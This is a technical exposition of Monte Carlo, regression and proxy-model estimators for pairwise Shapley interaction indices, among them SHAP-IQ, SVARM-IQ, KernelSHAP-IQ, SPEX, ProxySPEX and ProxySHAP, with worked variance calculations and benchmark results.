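Under marginal removal, v(S) is an average over background rows, and an analyst with limited compute may use only a few random rows for each coalition. The estimated second difference then varies with the choice of rows as well as the choice of coalition. Using the same rows in all four evaluations of v often cancels most of the noise from the rows.

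Suppose f = x1 · x2 + 10 · x3, and features 1 and 2 are both 1 in the row being explained. In the background data, x1 and x2 are 0, and x3 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is 1. Consider draws in which feature 3 is removed. If all four evaluations use the same background row, the term 10 · x3 is added twice and subtracted twice, so every draw gives 1. If each evaluation uses a separate background row, the four terms don't cancel, and the standard deviation of a draw is 20. A standard error of 0.1 would then require 40,000 draws.

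Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, call this kind of sharing diamond sampling, after the shape that the four coalitions form in a diagram of subsets, and prove when it helps. Write a, b, c and d for the outputs at S ∪ {i, j}, S ∪ {i}, S ∪ {j} and S. The variance of a − b − c + d is the sum of the four variances, minus twice

Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, c) + Cov(b, d) + Cov(c, d)

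plus twice

Cov(a, d) + Cov(b, c).

With independent draws, all six covariances are zero. Sharing therefore reduces the variance exactly when the first sum, which covers pairs of coalitions that differ by one feature, is larger than the second, which covers pairs that differ by two. This is usually true, because a model's outputs tend to be more alike when fewer inputs differ.

Sharing background rows can increase the variance. Suppose the output is x3 when exactly one of features 1 and 2 equals 1, and 0 otherwise, with the same background data as before. With feature 3 removed, a and d are 0, while b and c each equal the value of x3 in their background row. Shared rows make b and c identical, so the second difference has a variance of 4, compared with 2 for separate rows.

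Aghilar and colleagues found a failure of this type in a model of the exclusive-or function, where their shared estimator had higher variance than the independent one (the ratio of independent to shared variance was 0.86). On synthetic data with a three-feature interaction, the ratio was 3.58. They also tested ten attention heads, components that pass information between words, in the language model GPT-2. The condition held for all 45 pairs of heads, with a median ratio of 886.

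That last figure is little evidence of how much sharing background rows helps. The theorem compares sharing with an estimator that draws a new coalition and new rows for each of the four terms, which no direct estimator of the SII would do. For GPT-2, Aghilar and colleagues took the covariances from a stored table of losses for all 1,024 coalitions, so the gain comes from using one coalition in all four terms. Measuring the benefit of shared rows alone requires computing the covariances across rows with the coalition held fixed, then averaging them over coalitions. The same inequality applies, and a few hundred trial draws are enough to check it.

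The remaining choice is how many rows to use per coalition. Let σ² be the variance of the true second difference across coalitions, and τ² the extra variance from using a single shared row. With m coalitions and r rows each, the estimate has variance (σ² + τ²/r)/m and takes 4rm model calls. For a fixed number T of calls, the variance is 4(rσ² + τ²)/T, which is smallest at r = 1. If σ and τ are equal, using 100 rows per coalition gives about 50 times the variance of drawing a new coalition and a new row each time. This assumes that v is a plain average of model outputs, since a transformation after averaging would introduce bias when r is small. It also assumes that 100 calls take 100 times as long as one, which is often untrue on hardware that processes rows in batches.

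## Monte Carlo estimators that use every evaluation for every pair

Sample reuse draws single coalitions instead of second differences, so each evaluation updates the estimates of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. However, each update is much noisier, and sometimes sampling second differences is still better for this reason.

### The SII as one weighted sum

Let A be any coalition, r the number of members of the pair it contains (0, 1 or 2), and q the number of its other features. The value v(A) appears in exactly one of the pair's second differences, with a minus sign if r = 1 and a plus sign otherwise. Collecting the terms gives

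SII(i, j) = Σ w(A) · v(A), with w(A) = (−1)^r / ((n − 1) · C(n − 2, q))

where the sum runs over all 2^n coalitions. Moving to another pair changes the weights but not the values of v. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for any index that is a weighted sum of second differences, which covers STII, the Banzhaf index and the pair terms of FSII as well.

In the three-feature game, every weight is 1/2 or −1/2. For features 1 and 2, the sum is (0 − 10 − 4 + 0 + 20 − 10 − 4 + 32)/2 = 12, as before.

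### The SHAP-IQ estimator

SHAP-IQ estimates this sum by sampling its terms:

1. Choose a probability P(A) > 0 for every coalition, for instance by drawing a size uniformly from 0 to n and then a coalition of that size.
2. Draw a coalition A and evaluate v(A) once.
3. For every pair, compute w(A) · v(A) / P(A) and add it to that pair's running average.
4. Repeat m times.

Dividing by P(A) makes the estimator unbiased, because a coalition drawn half as often gets twice the weight. The estimator is also consistent, so it converges to the true index as m grows. If σ² is the variance of one draw for a pair, the probability of an error above ε is at most σ²/(mε²). This bound holds for any distribution of the draws and is usually much higher than the actual probability. Keeping a running sum of squares for each pair also gives a standard error without further model calls.

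Fumagalli and colleagues add two refinements. First, they subtract v(∅) from every value. This leaves the SII unchanged because the weights sum to zero over all coalitions. The weights in a random sample don't sum to zero, so without the subtraction a large v(∅) would add noise to every estimate. Second, they evaluate all the very small and very large coalitions and sample only the sizes in between. There are few coalitions at the extremes, so random draws would often repeat them. Working inwards from sizes 0 and n, they evaluate every coalition of a given size if the expected number of draws of that size is at least the number of such coalitions.

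Once the exact part covers sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n, which takes 2n + 2 evaluations, the SII estimates of all pairs add up to the correct total after any number of draws. This happens because the weights that a coalition of any other size gives to the different pairs sum to zero. The total is

(n/2) · (v(∅) + v(N)) − ½ · Σ (v({i}) + v(N \ {i})), summed over all features i.

In the three-feature game it is 48 − 24 = 24, which matches 12 + 6 + 6. The formula in the SHAP-IQ appendix has a plus sign before the second term, which would give 72. Checking the total is a useful test of the code, though a correct total doesn't show that any single pair is accurate.

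### Sample reuse in the three-feature game

When the coalition size is drawn uniformly, the empty and full coalitions each have probability 1/4, and the other six each have probability 1/12. The table lists what one draw adds to each pair's average, without the two refinements.

| Coalition | v | Probability | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 10 | 1/12 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
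| {2} | 4 | 1/12 | −24 | 24 | −24 |
| {3} | 0 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 20 | 1/12 | 120 | −120 | −120 |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 1/12 | −60 | 60 | −60 |
| {2, 3} | 4 | 1/12 | −24 | −24 | 24 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 32 | 1/4 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Mean | | | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The means are correct, but the single-draw estimates for features 1 and 2 range from −60 to 120. Their standard deviation is 53, compared with 6 for a sampled second difference, which takes four evaluations. After eight draws, sample reuse still has a standard error of 19 for this pair, although evaluating each of the eight coalitions once would give the exact answer.

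This spread has almost nothing to do with the interaction. Thies and colleagues give the exact variance of the average of m draws:

(1/m) · (Σ v(A)² · w(A)² / P(A) − SII²)

The sum contains the squares of the values, and the interaction enters only through the small term subtracted at the end. The large common part of the four values cancels within each draw when we use second differences, but only on average over many draws when we reuse samples. Adding 100 to every value in the game does not change any interaction or second difference, but it raises the standard deviation of a sample-reuse draw from 53 to 488 if v(∅) is not subtracted.

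### How the error grows with the number of features

Thies and colleagues prove that if no value of v exceeds M in magnitude and sizes are drawn uniformly, the variance for a pair is at most a constant times M² · n/m. For single Shapley values, the factor n becomes log n, and for groups of three it becomes n². The bound can't be improved in general, because without centring, the variance reaches this rate even for a constant v, which has no interactions.

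Working through the sum in their proof gives the factor exactly. The variance is at most M²/m times

2(n + 1) + 4(n + 1)H/(n − 1), with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1).

For 50 features this is 121. If v is a probability, so that M = 1, 10,000 evaluations guarantee a standard error of at most 0.11 for each pair, and 1.2 million guarantee at most 0.01.

With 50 features, two coalitions, the pair alone and everything except the pair, account for 43% of this factor of 121. The coalition {i, j} has a weight of 1/49 in the pair's SII but comes up only once in about 62,000 draws, and the estimator then multiplies its value by 1,275. In a run of 10,000 draws, there is a 73% chance that neither coalition appears for a given pair. The estimated standard error will then usually be too small, and you can't tell this from the output.

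Evaluating all coalitions with at most 2 or at least 48 features takes 2,552 evaluations and removes the problem. It also lowers the factor for the remaining draws from 121 to 55.

Another remedy is to draw small and large coalitions more often. In their experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues chose size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), the distribution used by KernelSHAP, a regression method for single Shapley values. If sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n are exact, the same calculation gives a factor of 61 for 50 features, compared with 107 for uniform sizes, and 157 compared with 1,017 for 500 features. The growth in proportion to n therefore comes from choosing sizes uniformly, since the factor grows only with the square of log n under the KernelSHAP distribution.

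For a single pair, the factor stays at 16 for any n if P(A) is proportional to the absolute value of that pair's weight on v(A). No single distribution can do this for every pair's SII at once, but one can for the Banzhaf index. Its weights all have the same magnitude, so we can choose A by a fair coin flip for each feature, and every draw is 4v(A) or −4v(A) for every pair. Sample reuse started with Banzhaf values, and Thies and colleagues credit it to Wang and Jia.

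### When second differences are the better choice

A rough calculation shows which method needs fewer evaluations. Let B be the budget, V the typical size of v after subtracting a constant, and σ the typical standard deviation of a pair's second difference. For all pairs at once:

- Sampling orders of the features takes about n² evaluations per draw for every pair, so the variance is about n²σ²/B. Sampling each pair separately doubles it.
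- Sample reuse with uniform sizes has a variance of about 2nV²/B.

The two estimators are equally accurate when V = σ√(n/2). With 50 features, sample reuse is more accurate if v is less than about 5 times as large as the spread of the second differences. With 1,000 features, the limit rises to about 22 times.

For a classifier with 50 features whose centred output is typically around 0.5, sample reuse has about a quarter of the variance of sampling orders if second differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.02, which is plausible when the output depends mainly on the features' individual effects, sample reuse has about 25 times the variance of sampling orders.

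This argument is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because it uses a typical size of v in a worst-case bound, it leaves out the exact treatment of small and large coalitions, and σ can differ greatly from pair to pair. A few hundred trial evaluations are enough to estimate V and σ for a given model.

Two extreme cases don't need the calculation. In an additive model, every second difference is zero, so one draw per pair gives the exact answer, while sample reuse without further precautions returns noise. If the analyst cares about only one pair, there are no other pairs for which to reuse the evaluations. Even with the best P(A) for that pair, the reuse estimator has variance of about 16V²/B, compared with 4σ²/B for second differences, so second differences are better unless σ exceeds 2V.

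Results for single Shapley values show the same pattern. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven estimators on eight games, with about 100 evaluations per feature. Plain sample reuse roughly matched sampling by orders on a language model with 14 words and an image model with 16 patches. On the five games with 30 or more features, the mean squared error of plain sample reuse was 13 to 200 times higher than that of sampling by orders. These ratios shouldn't be applied directly to interactions, because sampling by orders has an extra advantage for single features. Each order updates the estimate for every feature, but when estimating interactions it updates only neighbouring pairs.

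### Centring and sampling complements

The noise comes from the size of v, so subtracting a constant that makes v smaller reduces the noise without changing the interactions. The average of v over the coalitions being sampled is usually a better constant than v(∅). It should come from separate trial draws, because computing it from the draws used for the estimate introduces a small bias. The analyst must subtract the same constant in the exact part.

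The main effects of the features make v large for some coalitions and small for others. A constant can't remove these effects, but evaluating each coalition A together with its complement N \ A can. If A contains both i and j, its complement contains neither, and if A contains only one of them, its complement contains the other, so the weight has the same sign for A and its complement. Its magnitude is also equal for the two, for the same reason that complements could be paired when sampling second differences.

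It follows that replacing every v(A) with v(N \ A) leaves the pairwise SII unchanged, and so does replacing both with their average:

(v(A) + v(N \ A)) / 2

If the model is additive, this average is the same for every A, because each feature belongs to exactly one of the two coalitions. The average equals (v(∅) + v(N))/2. Subtracting it leaves zero for every A, so every estimate is exactly zero from the first draw.

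In other models, the centred average equals −½ times the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups that A splits, meaning groups with some members inside A and some outside. A single feature can't be split, so main effects contribute nothing. The remaining noise comes from interactions, including those of other pairs.

In the three-feature game, the exact part consists of ∅ and N. The other six coalitions are sampled with equal probability, and their average value is 8.

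| Method, for features 1 and 2 | Evaluations per draw | Standard deviation | Variance × evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample reuse | 1 | 52.7 | 2,776 |
| ∅ and N exact | 1 | 30.5 | 932 |
| ∅ and N exact, centred on 8 | 1 | 18.9 | 356 |
| The same, with complements | 2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Second differences | 4 | 6 | 144 |

The last column allows a comparison at an equal number of evaluations. The paired averages are 7 for {1} and {2, 3}, 7 for {2} and {1, 3}, and 10 for {3} and {1, 2}, so little variation is left after subtracting 8. For the other two pairs, the standard deviation with complements is 3.7, which is still below 6 at half the evaluations. The method looks better in a game this small because there are few other interactions to add noise, but the order of the steps should be similar in larger games, and none of the steps takes many extra evaluations.

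*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* splits v into the even part above and an odd part, (v(A) − v(N \ A))/2, and shows that single Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Pairwise SII, by contrast, depends only on the even part. A constant added to v cancels in the odd part but remains in the even part, so centring matters more for interactions. An estimator can use the same evaluations for both, taking the difference between the values of a coalition and its complement for single features and their sum for pairs.

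The FSII and Banzhaf pair terms have the same symmetry as the SII, but the STII doesn't. Sampling complements is still unbiased for the STII if each coalition keeps its own weight, but the main effects no longer cancel. The SHAP-IQ estimator in the shapiq package has an option for sampling complements, which is off by default.

### SVARM-IQ

An estimator can sort the sampled values into groups within which they vary less, instead of correcting v beforehand. SVARM-IQ (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024), which handles interactions of any order, sorts the values by coalition size and by overlap with the pair.

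For each pair, every coalition belongs to exactly one group, or stratum, given by which members of the pair it contains and how many other features it has. There are four possible overlaps and n − 1 possible numbers of other features, so each pair has 4(n − 1) strata. Write a(q), b(q), c(q) and d(q) for the average of v over the coalitions with q other features that contain both i and j, only i, only j, or neither. Then

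SII(i, j) = 1/(n − 1) · Σ (a(q) − b(q) − c(q) + d(q)), summed over q from 0 to n − 2.

The algorithm estimates these averages as follows:

1. Evaluate every coalition of sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n. Continue inwards by the same rule as SHAP-IQ while the budget allows. The averages of these strata are then exact.
2. Draw one of the remaining sizes at random, draw a coalition of that size, and evaluate v once.
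3. For every pair, find the stratum to which the coalition belongs and update its running mean.
4. When the budget is used up, insert the means into the formula.

With 50 features, a sampled coalition of 20 contains both members of 190 pairs, exactly one member of 600 and neither member of 435. One evaluation therefore updates one mean for each of the 1,225 pairs. The program does not need the probabilities P(A), because every coalition within a stratum is equally likely. It can also compute other indices from the same means by changing the weights.

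Averaging within strata removes all noise from coalition size. In the 100-feature game of Gutiérrez and colleagues, v depends only on size, so every coalition in a stratum has the same value and one visit to each stratum gives the exact answer. A constant added to v also cancels if every stratum has been visited. Main effects of the other features still add noise, since two coalitions of equal size can contain different features. Sampling each coalition together with its complement removes this noise too, because the two always fall into a matching pair of strata with the same sign, so their main effects add up to a constant.

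Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the mean squared error for a pair's SII is at most 2/B′ times the sum of the variances within its sampled strata, where B′ is the budget left for random draws. With about 4n strata of similar variance, the error again scales as n/B′, but it depends on the variation within strata rather than on the size of v.

The guarantee requires at least one sample in every stratum. The proof ensures this with a warm-up that evaluates a separate coalition for each stratum. With 50 features, the warm-up takes 230,300 evaluations, so the guarantee doesn't apply at any budget people would realistically use. The practical version skips the warm-up, and its published pseudocode leaves the estimate for any unsampled stratum at 0.

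Empty strata are common at moderate budgets. The stratum that contains both i and j and nothing else consists of a single coalition. With 50 features and a budget of 10,000, the algorithm makes about 211 draws of size 2, for 1,225 possible pairs. For most pairs, this stratum stays empty and the algorithm counts v({i, j}) as zero, which shifts the estimate by v({i, j})/49. Strata with one or two additional features get only about 0.5 and 1 draws on average, respectively. The automatic rule evaluates every coalition of size 2 only when the budget reaches about 57,700. It makes sense to override this rule and use 2,450 evaluations to cover all coalitions of sizes 2 and 48. It also makes sense to centre v first, so that 0 is at least a reasonable guess for a missing value.

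Memory also limits the method, which stores 2n(n − 1)² means, or 240,100 for 50 features and about 2 billion for 1,000. SHAP-IQ stores only a mean and a sum of squares for each pair.

### The original experiments

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ in 2023 on a sentiment classifier for 14-word film reviews, an image classifier with 14 image regions, and synthetic games with 30 features. On the sentiment classifier, SHAP-IQ had clearly lower errors than sampling by orders for SII and STII. For FSII, a regression method was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on that classifier but less accurate on the synthetic games. They also combined SII estimates up to order four into k-SII scores, and found an early hint of the noise problem: the exact part of the estimator gave better scores alone than with the random draws added, even though the exact part alone is biased.

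In 2024, Kolpaczki and colleagues compared SVARM-IQ with both earlier methods on language and image models with up to 16 features. It had the lowest errors for SII and was best at identifying the ten strongest interactions, but regression again had lower errors for FSII. In one example, an image classifier had to recognise a photo of two Labradors, divided into 16 patches. With 5,000 of the 65,536 possible evaluations, the SVARM-IQ scores were almost indistinguishable by eye from the exact ones, while those from sampling by orders were visibly wrong. The exact scores were positive for pairs of patches showing different parts of a face, such as eyes and mouth, and negative for pairs that both showed eyes.

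Apart from the synthetic games, all these models had few enough features to evaluate every coalition, and some budgets for the sentiment classifier covered all 16,384. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about models with 50 or more features, where sampling is needed. In the 2026 benchmark by Thies and colleagues, both methods are baselines and have higher errors than fitted proxy models, and sample reuse is most useful for correcting the proxy's errors.

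## Estimating interactions by fitting a regression or a proxy model

Centring and sampling complements remove part of the noise in sample reuse, and fitting a model to the sampled values can remove more. Suppose v̂ is a function that approximates v and whose interactions we can compute exactly. Since the SII is linear,

SII of v = SII of v̂ + SII of (v − v̂)

for every pair. The first term needs no sampling beyond the fit itself, and the second contains only what the fit missed. If a fit that absorbs the main effects turns values of around 0.5 into residuals of around 0.05, sample reuse can estimate the second term with a hundredth of the evaluations, because its variance grows with the square of the values.

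The methods below differ in what they fit and how they treat the second term. Regression methods use weights that make that term exactly zero once the sample includes every coalition. Tree-based methods either ignore it, which introduces bias, or estimate it.

### Regression for FSII

FSII is defined by a weighted fit, so the obvious estimator runs the same fit on a sample. Draw coalitions with probabilities P(S), evaluate v, and choose a number a(i) for each feature and b(i, j) for each pair to minimise

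Σ (μ(s) / P(S)) · (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ a(i) − Σ b(i, j))², with μ(s) = 1/C(n − 2, s − 1)

The outer sum runs over the sampled coalitions, and the inner sums run over the features and pairs inside S. All the a and b coefficients together must add up to v(N) − v(∅). The fitted b(i, j) estimates the pair's FSII. Dividing by P(S) has the same purpose as in SHAP-IQ.

Each pair has its own coefficient, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of n.

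| Features | Constant | Single terms | Pair terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1,225 | 1,276 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,051 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 500,501 |

The budget, including the evaluations of the empty and full coalitions, must be at least as large as the number of coefficients. With fewer evaluations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The three-feature game has seven coefficients. If only six coalitions are evaluated, leaving out {1, 3} and {2, 3}, a perfect fit has single terms of 10, 4 and 0, a term of 6 for features 1 and 2, and two remaining pair terms that add up to 12. The data don't determine whether those two are 6 and 6, 12 and 0, or 100 and −88. Even the term of 6 is wrong, since the FSII of features 1 and 2 is 12. A penalty on large coefficients, as in the LASSO, a regression method that sets many of them to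 zero, would select one of these solutions, but the split of the 12 would depend only on the penalty.

A budget slightly above the minimum isn't much better, because effects of larger groups that the model's terms can't express distort the fit. For regressions on normally distributed inputs, the squared error from such effects is roughly proportional to p/(m − p), where p is the number of coefficients and m the number of samples. As a rough guide for 50 features, this factor is 10 at 1,400 evaluations, 1 at 2,552 and 0.15 at 10,000. Computation also limits the number of features. Solving the problem for 1,000 features in the standard way requires a matrix of 500,501 by 500,501 numbers, about two terabytes.

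*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) handles small budgets by including only some of the interaction terms in the regression. It aims to improve Shapley value estimates, and including half of the pairs already helps. The method is less useful for estimating pair scores, because a pair left out of the regression gets no score and its effect is attributed to the remaining terms.

### KernelSHAP-IQ: a regression for the SII

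Researchers long had no comparable regression for the SII, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, note that this gap was part of the motivation for FSII. Their method works in stages:

1. Fit single terms only, with the weights μ(s) above. This is KernelSHAP, and the result is an estimate of the Shapley values.
2. From each sampled v(S) − v(∅), subtract the Shapley values of the features in S.
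3. Fit the residuals with one unknown per pair, where each coalition's prediction is −½ times the sum of the unknowns for all pairs that it splits, meaning pairs with exactly one member in S.

The factor −½ comes from k-SII, in which each pair adds its SII to the total and subtracts half of it from each of its two features. These three contributions cancel if S contains both features, but the −½ remains if S contains only one.

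In step 3, a coalition of size s between 2 and n − 2 has weight 1/C(n − 4, s − 2), and coalitions of sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n have a very large weight. *KernelSHAP-IQ* proves for n ≥ 4 that the solution approaches the exact SII as that large weight grows, provided the sample contains all coalitions. For interactions among three or more features, the paper has only a conjecture, which held in numerical checks.

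Even the three-feature game, where the Shapley values are 17, 11 and 4, shows the mechanism. A coalition and its complement split the same pairs of features, so the fit depends only on the average of their two residuals.

| Coalition and complement | Residuals | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3} | −7 and −11 | −9 | −½ · (SII(1, 2) + SII(1, 3)) |
| {2} and {1, 3} | −7 and −11 | −9 | −½ · (SII(1, 2) + SII(2, 3)) |
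| {3} and {1, 2} | −4 and −8 | −6 | −½ · (SII(1, 3) + SII(2, 3)) |

The three equations have the solution 12, 6 and 6, the exact SII.

Fumagalli and colleagues warn that errors in an early step carry over into later steps. For pairs, sampling each coalition together with its complement avoids this. The Shapley values subtracted from the values of the two coalitions always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so errors in the individual Shapley values from step 1 cancel in the average.

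A simpler variant fits single and pair terms together with the KernelSHAP weights. It did well with few model evaluations, but it doesn't converge to the SII, so it suits quick exploration better than final numbers. In tests on real models with 8 to 16 features, the staged version was clearly more accurate than permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ on two regression tasks, and about as accurate as SVARM-IQ on a language model with 14-word inputs.

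### What complement sampling does to a regression

*PolySHAP* also explains why sampling each coalition together with its complement helps regression so much. With this paired sampling, KernelSHAP returns exactly the same Shapley values as a regression that includes all pair terms, provided there are enough samples to determine the larger regression. A special case is Mayer and Wüthrich's result that paired sampling is exact for games with no interactions among more than two features.

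To see why, let z(i) be 1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. Going from a coalition to its complement reverses the sign of every z(i) but doesn't change the products z(i) · z(j). In a sample of complementary coalitions with equal weights, each z(i) is therefore uncorrelated with the products, and adding the products to the regression doesn't change the coefficient of z(i). The Shapley value of feature i in the fitted function is twice this coefficient, so it doesn't change either.

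The same argument applies to pair scores, one order higher. A pair's term in the FSII regression is four times the coefficient of z(i) · z(j). Products of three variables change sign under complementation, so leaving them out does not affect the pair estimates. If no group of four or more features has an effect of its own, the regression on complementary coalitions returns the exact SII of every pair once it has enough samples to determine all the terms.

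However, using complements doesn't reduce the number of pair terms. Each coalition and its complement give only one equation for the constant and the products. With 50 features, the constant and the products make up 1,226 unknowns, so the regression needs at least 2,452 evaluations, compared with 1,276 without complements. KernelSHAP without pair terms can run on about 50 evaluations, but it produces no pair scores.

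### SPEX: searching for a few large interactions

A regression with one unknown per pair is out of reach for a 1,000-word text. SPEX avoids it by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for them directly. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, start by writing v as

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|, over all T ⊆ N

The factor is 1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 otherwise. The numbers F(T) are called Fourier coefficients, and for pairs they match the coefficients of z(i) · z(j) above. A pair's Banzhaf interaction index is 4F({i, j}). Its SII also includes larger groups of even size:

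SII(i, j) = 4 · Σ F(T)/(|T| − 1), over all T of even size that contain i and j

The search takes four steps:

1. Evaluate v on 256 coalitions, chosen by a random linear rule. A transform of these values sorts all 2^n Fourier coefficients into 256 bins and returns the total of each bin.
2. Repeat this with the presence of a fixed set of features reversed in every coalition. The sign of F(T) flips if the set contains an odd number of T's members.
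3. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, its pattern of sign flips over several such sets identifies T. The sets come from an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from a noisy line.
4. Remove the identified coefficients from the other bins and try again. Three independent rules are in use, so coefficients that share a bin under one rule can be separate under another.

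With the published settings, this takes about 3 · 256 · 5 · log2(n) evaluations, where 5 is roughly the largest group size that the code can identify. That is about 25,500 evaluations for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000. The second figure is less than a tenth of the number of coefficients in the full regression for 1,000 features.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on sentiment classification and two question-answering datasets. For long inputs, its fitted function predicted the model's output on randomly masked text up to 20% better than single-feature methods did. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

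The method requires sparsity. If thousands of coefficients have similar sizes, every bin contains several and the decoding fails. Kang and colleagues note this limitation and add that the number of evaluations may still be too high when each model call is slow.

### ProxySPEX: letting boosted trees find the interactions

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model calls by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three features has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it usually do too. To check this, they ran SPEX on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its fit explained more than 90% of the variance. They then took each group with one of the largest coefficients, dropped one feature at a time, and counted how many of the resulting groups also had coefficients among the largest. On average, more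 than 80% did. This is good evidence for those two tasks, which used the fairly small models DistilBERT and CLIP, but weaker evidence for other kinds of model.

Boosted trees suit this structure because a tree adds one feature at a time to a path. ProxySPEX fits them to sampled coalitions, with the presence or absence of each feature as the inputs and v as the target. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients, keeps the largest, and re-estimates them by regression if this improves the fit. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit's accuracy on both tasks.

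ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Total time fell less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. Butler and colleagues used 2 to 8 times n · log2(n) model calls, which is 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. With that many calls, the trees predicted masked outputs 15% to 25% better than a LASSO without interactions.

They also used ProxySPEX to decide which of the 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama language model to remove. They used 5,000 evaluations, slightly more than the 4,657 coefficients in a full pairwise regression. Removing the heads selected with ProxySPEX reduced test accuracy less than removing those selected with the LASSO.

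The method does poorly when interactions are strong but not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues confirmed this on a synthetic function built from ten random groups of five features, with no smaller groups. The method fails here because the tree-fitting algorithm chooses each split for its immediate benefit. Suppose v is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. The second difference is −2, but if each feature is independently present with probability ½, the average of v is ½ whether or not the first feature is present. Splitting on that feature doesn't improve the fit, so the algorithm has no basis for making the first split needed to find the interaction.

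ProxySPEX samples coalitions by coin flips, which suits the Banzhaf index but not the SII. Its trees are therefore trained without data for most of the coalition sizes that count in the SII. For example, an effect that requires ten features to be present appears in one of 1,024 coin-flip coalitions, but in one of 11 coalitions whose size is drawn uniformly. Since the reported accuracy was also measured on coin-flip coalitions, the proxy can score well and still give a poor SII.

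### ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also fits trees, but it samples coalition sizes uniformly and skips the Fourier coefficients:

1. Draw m coalitions, choosing sizes uniformly and never repeating a coalition, and evaluate v on each.
2. Fit boosted trees (XGBoost by default) that predict v(S) from the presence or absence of each feature.
3. Compute the trees' interactions exactly, with the leaf formula for tree ensembles.
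4. Optionally, apply sample reuse to the residuals v(S) − v̂(S) of the same m coalitions and add the result.

Skipping the Fourier step is usually faster and avoids discarding small coefficients. A tree of depth d can have up to about 4^d Fourier coefficients, and Thies and colleagues found the direct formula faster in most of their timing comparisons, by factors from 2 to more than 10,000. In their experiments, ProxySPEX kept just enough coefficients to account for 95% of the sum of the squared coefficients. A pair's SII adds up many coefficients, so small ones can matter together. When they raised the threshold, the ProxySPEX estimates moved closer to those of ProxySHAP but took more computation.

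Thies and colleagues also tried a linear model with one term per interaction as the proxy, and it was sometimes more accurate than the tree ensembles. As with any regression of this kind, though, the number of terms soon exceeds the budget.

### When to correct the proxy

Without step 4, the estimates are the exact interactions of the proxy rather than the game. Suppose a proxy for the three-feature game has learned everything except the effect of the triple, so v̂(N) is 20 instead of 32. Its pair scores are 6, 0 and 0 instead of 12, 6 and 6, a bias of −6 for every pair. More sampling removes this bias only if the trees learn the effect of the triple.

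The residual is 12 for the full coalition and 0 for all others. When coalition sizes are uniform, sample reuse draws the full coalition a quarter of the time, and each such draw contributes a value of 12 · ½ / ¼ = 24 to each pair's average. The mean correction is therefore 24/4 = 6, which is the missing amount, and a single draw has a standard deviation of 10.4. The same estimator applied directly to v had a standard deviation of 53 for features 1 and 2. With m independent draws, the correction replaces a squared bias of 36 with a variance of 108/m, so it lowers the mean squared error when m is at least 4.

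In larger games the correction needs many more draws, since the variance bound for sample reuse on pairs grows in proportion to n. Let R be the typical size of the residuals and d the proxy's bias for a pair. Using the rough variance of 2nR²/m for sample reuse, the correction reduces the squared error when

m > 2n · (R/d)²

With 50 features, residuals of 0.05 and a bias of 0.005, the threshold is 10,000 evaluations. Improving on the proxy takes more evaluations for pairs whose interactions it already estimates more accurately.

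Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the budget is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions of order k, which for pairs means much larger than n. In medium-sized games, the correction only helped at budgets above 10,000 evaluations. With enough evaluations, it improved pair scores in games with up to 90 features. For triples, it made the scores worse in games with more than 30 features, even at large budgets.

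The variance bound assumes that the residuals don't depend on the sample, which isn't true when the same coalitions are used to fit the trees and to correct them. If the trees reproduce every sampled value exactly, the residuals and the correction are all zero, even if the trees are wrong for other coalitions. Splitting the sample into separate parts for fitting and correction avoids this, but it gave worse estimates in the paper's tests, presumably because the trees had less data.

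### The 2026 benchmark

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 features, explaining 30 predictions in each. They compared it with sampling by orders, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX. The main measure was relative MSE, the summed squared error divided by the summed squares of the true interactions, so a method that reported zero for every pair would score 1.

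ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. Before it, ProxySPEX was the best method at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones. KernelSHAP-IQ still had the lowest error for pairs on some datasets with around 35 features, such as Soybean, Ionosphere and Students Dropout, when the budget was large. This makes sense because a model with 35 features has only 631 coefficients up to order two, and with thousands of evaluations a regression can estimate them well without relying on trees.

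The default of 100 trees with a depth of 6 was a poor choice for the three datasets with more than 1,000 features (1,024, 1,617 and 1,776). On the two largest, 2,000 trees with a depth of 3 and a lower learning rate gave clearly better estimates at every budget tested. Shallow trees generally worked well with few samples, and deeper trees became useful as the budget grew. An automatic search over settings improved the estimates further, but it took a lot of computing time because it tried 200 configurations for each fit.

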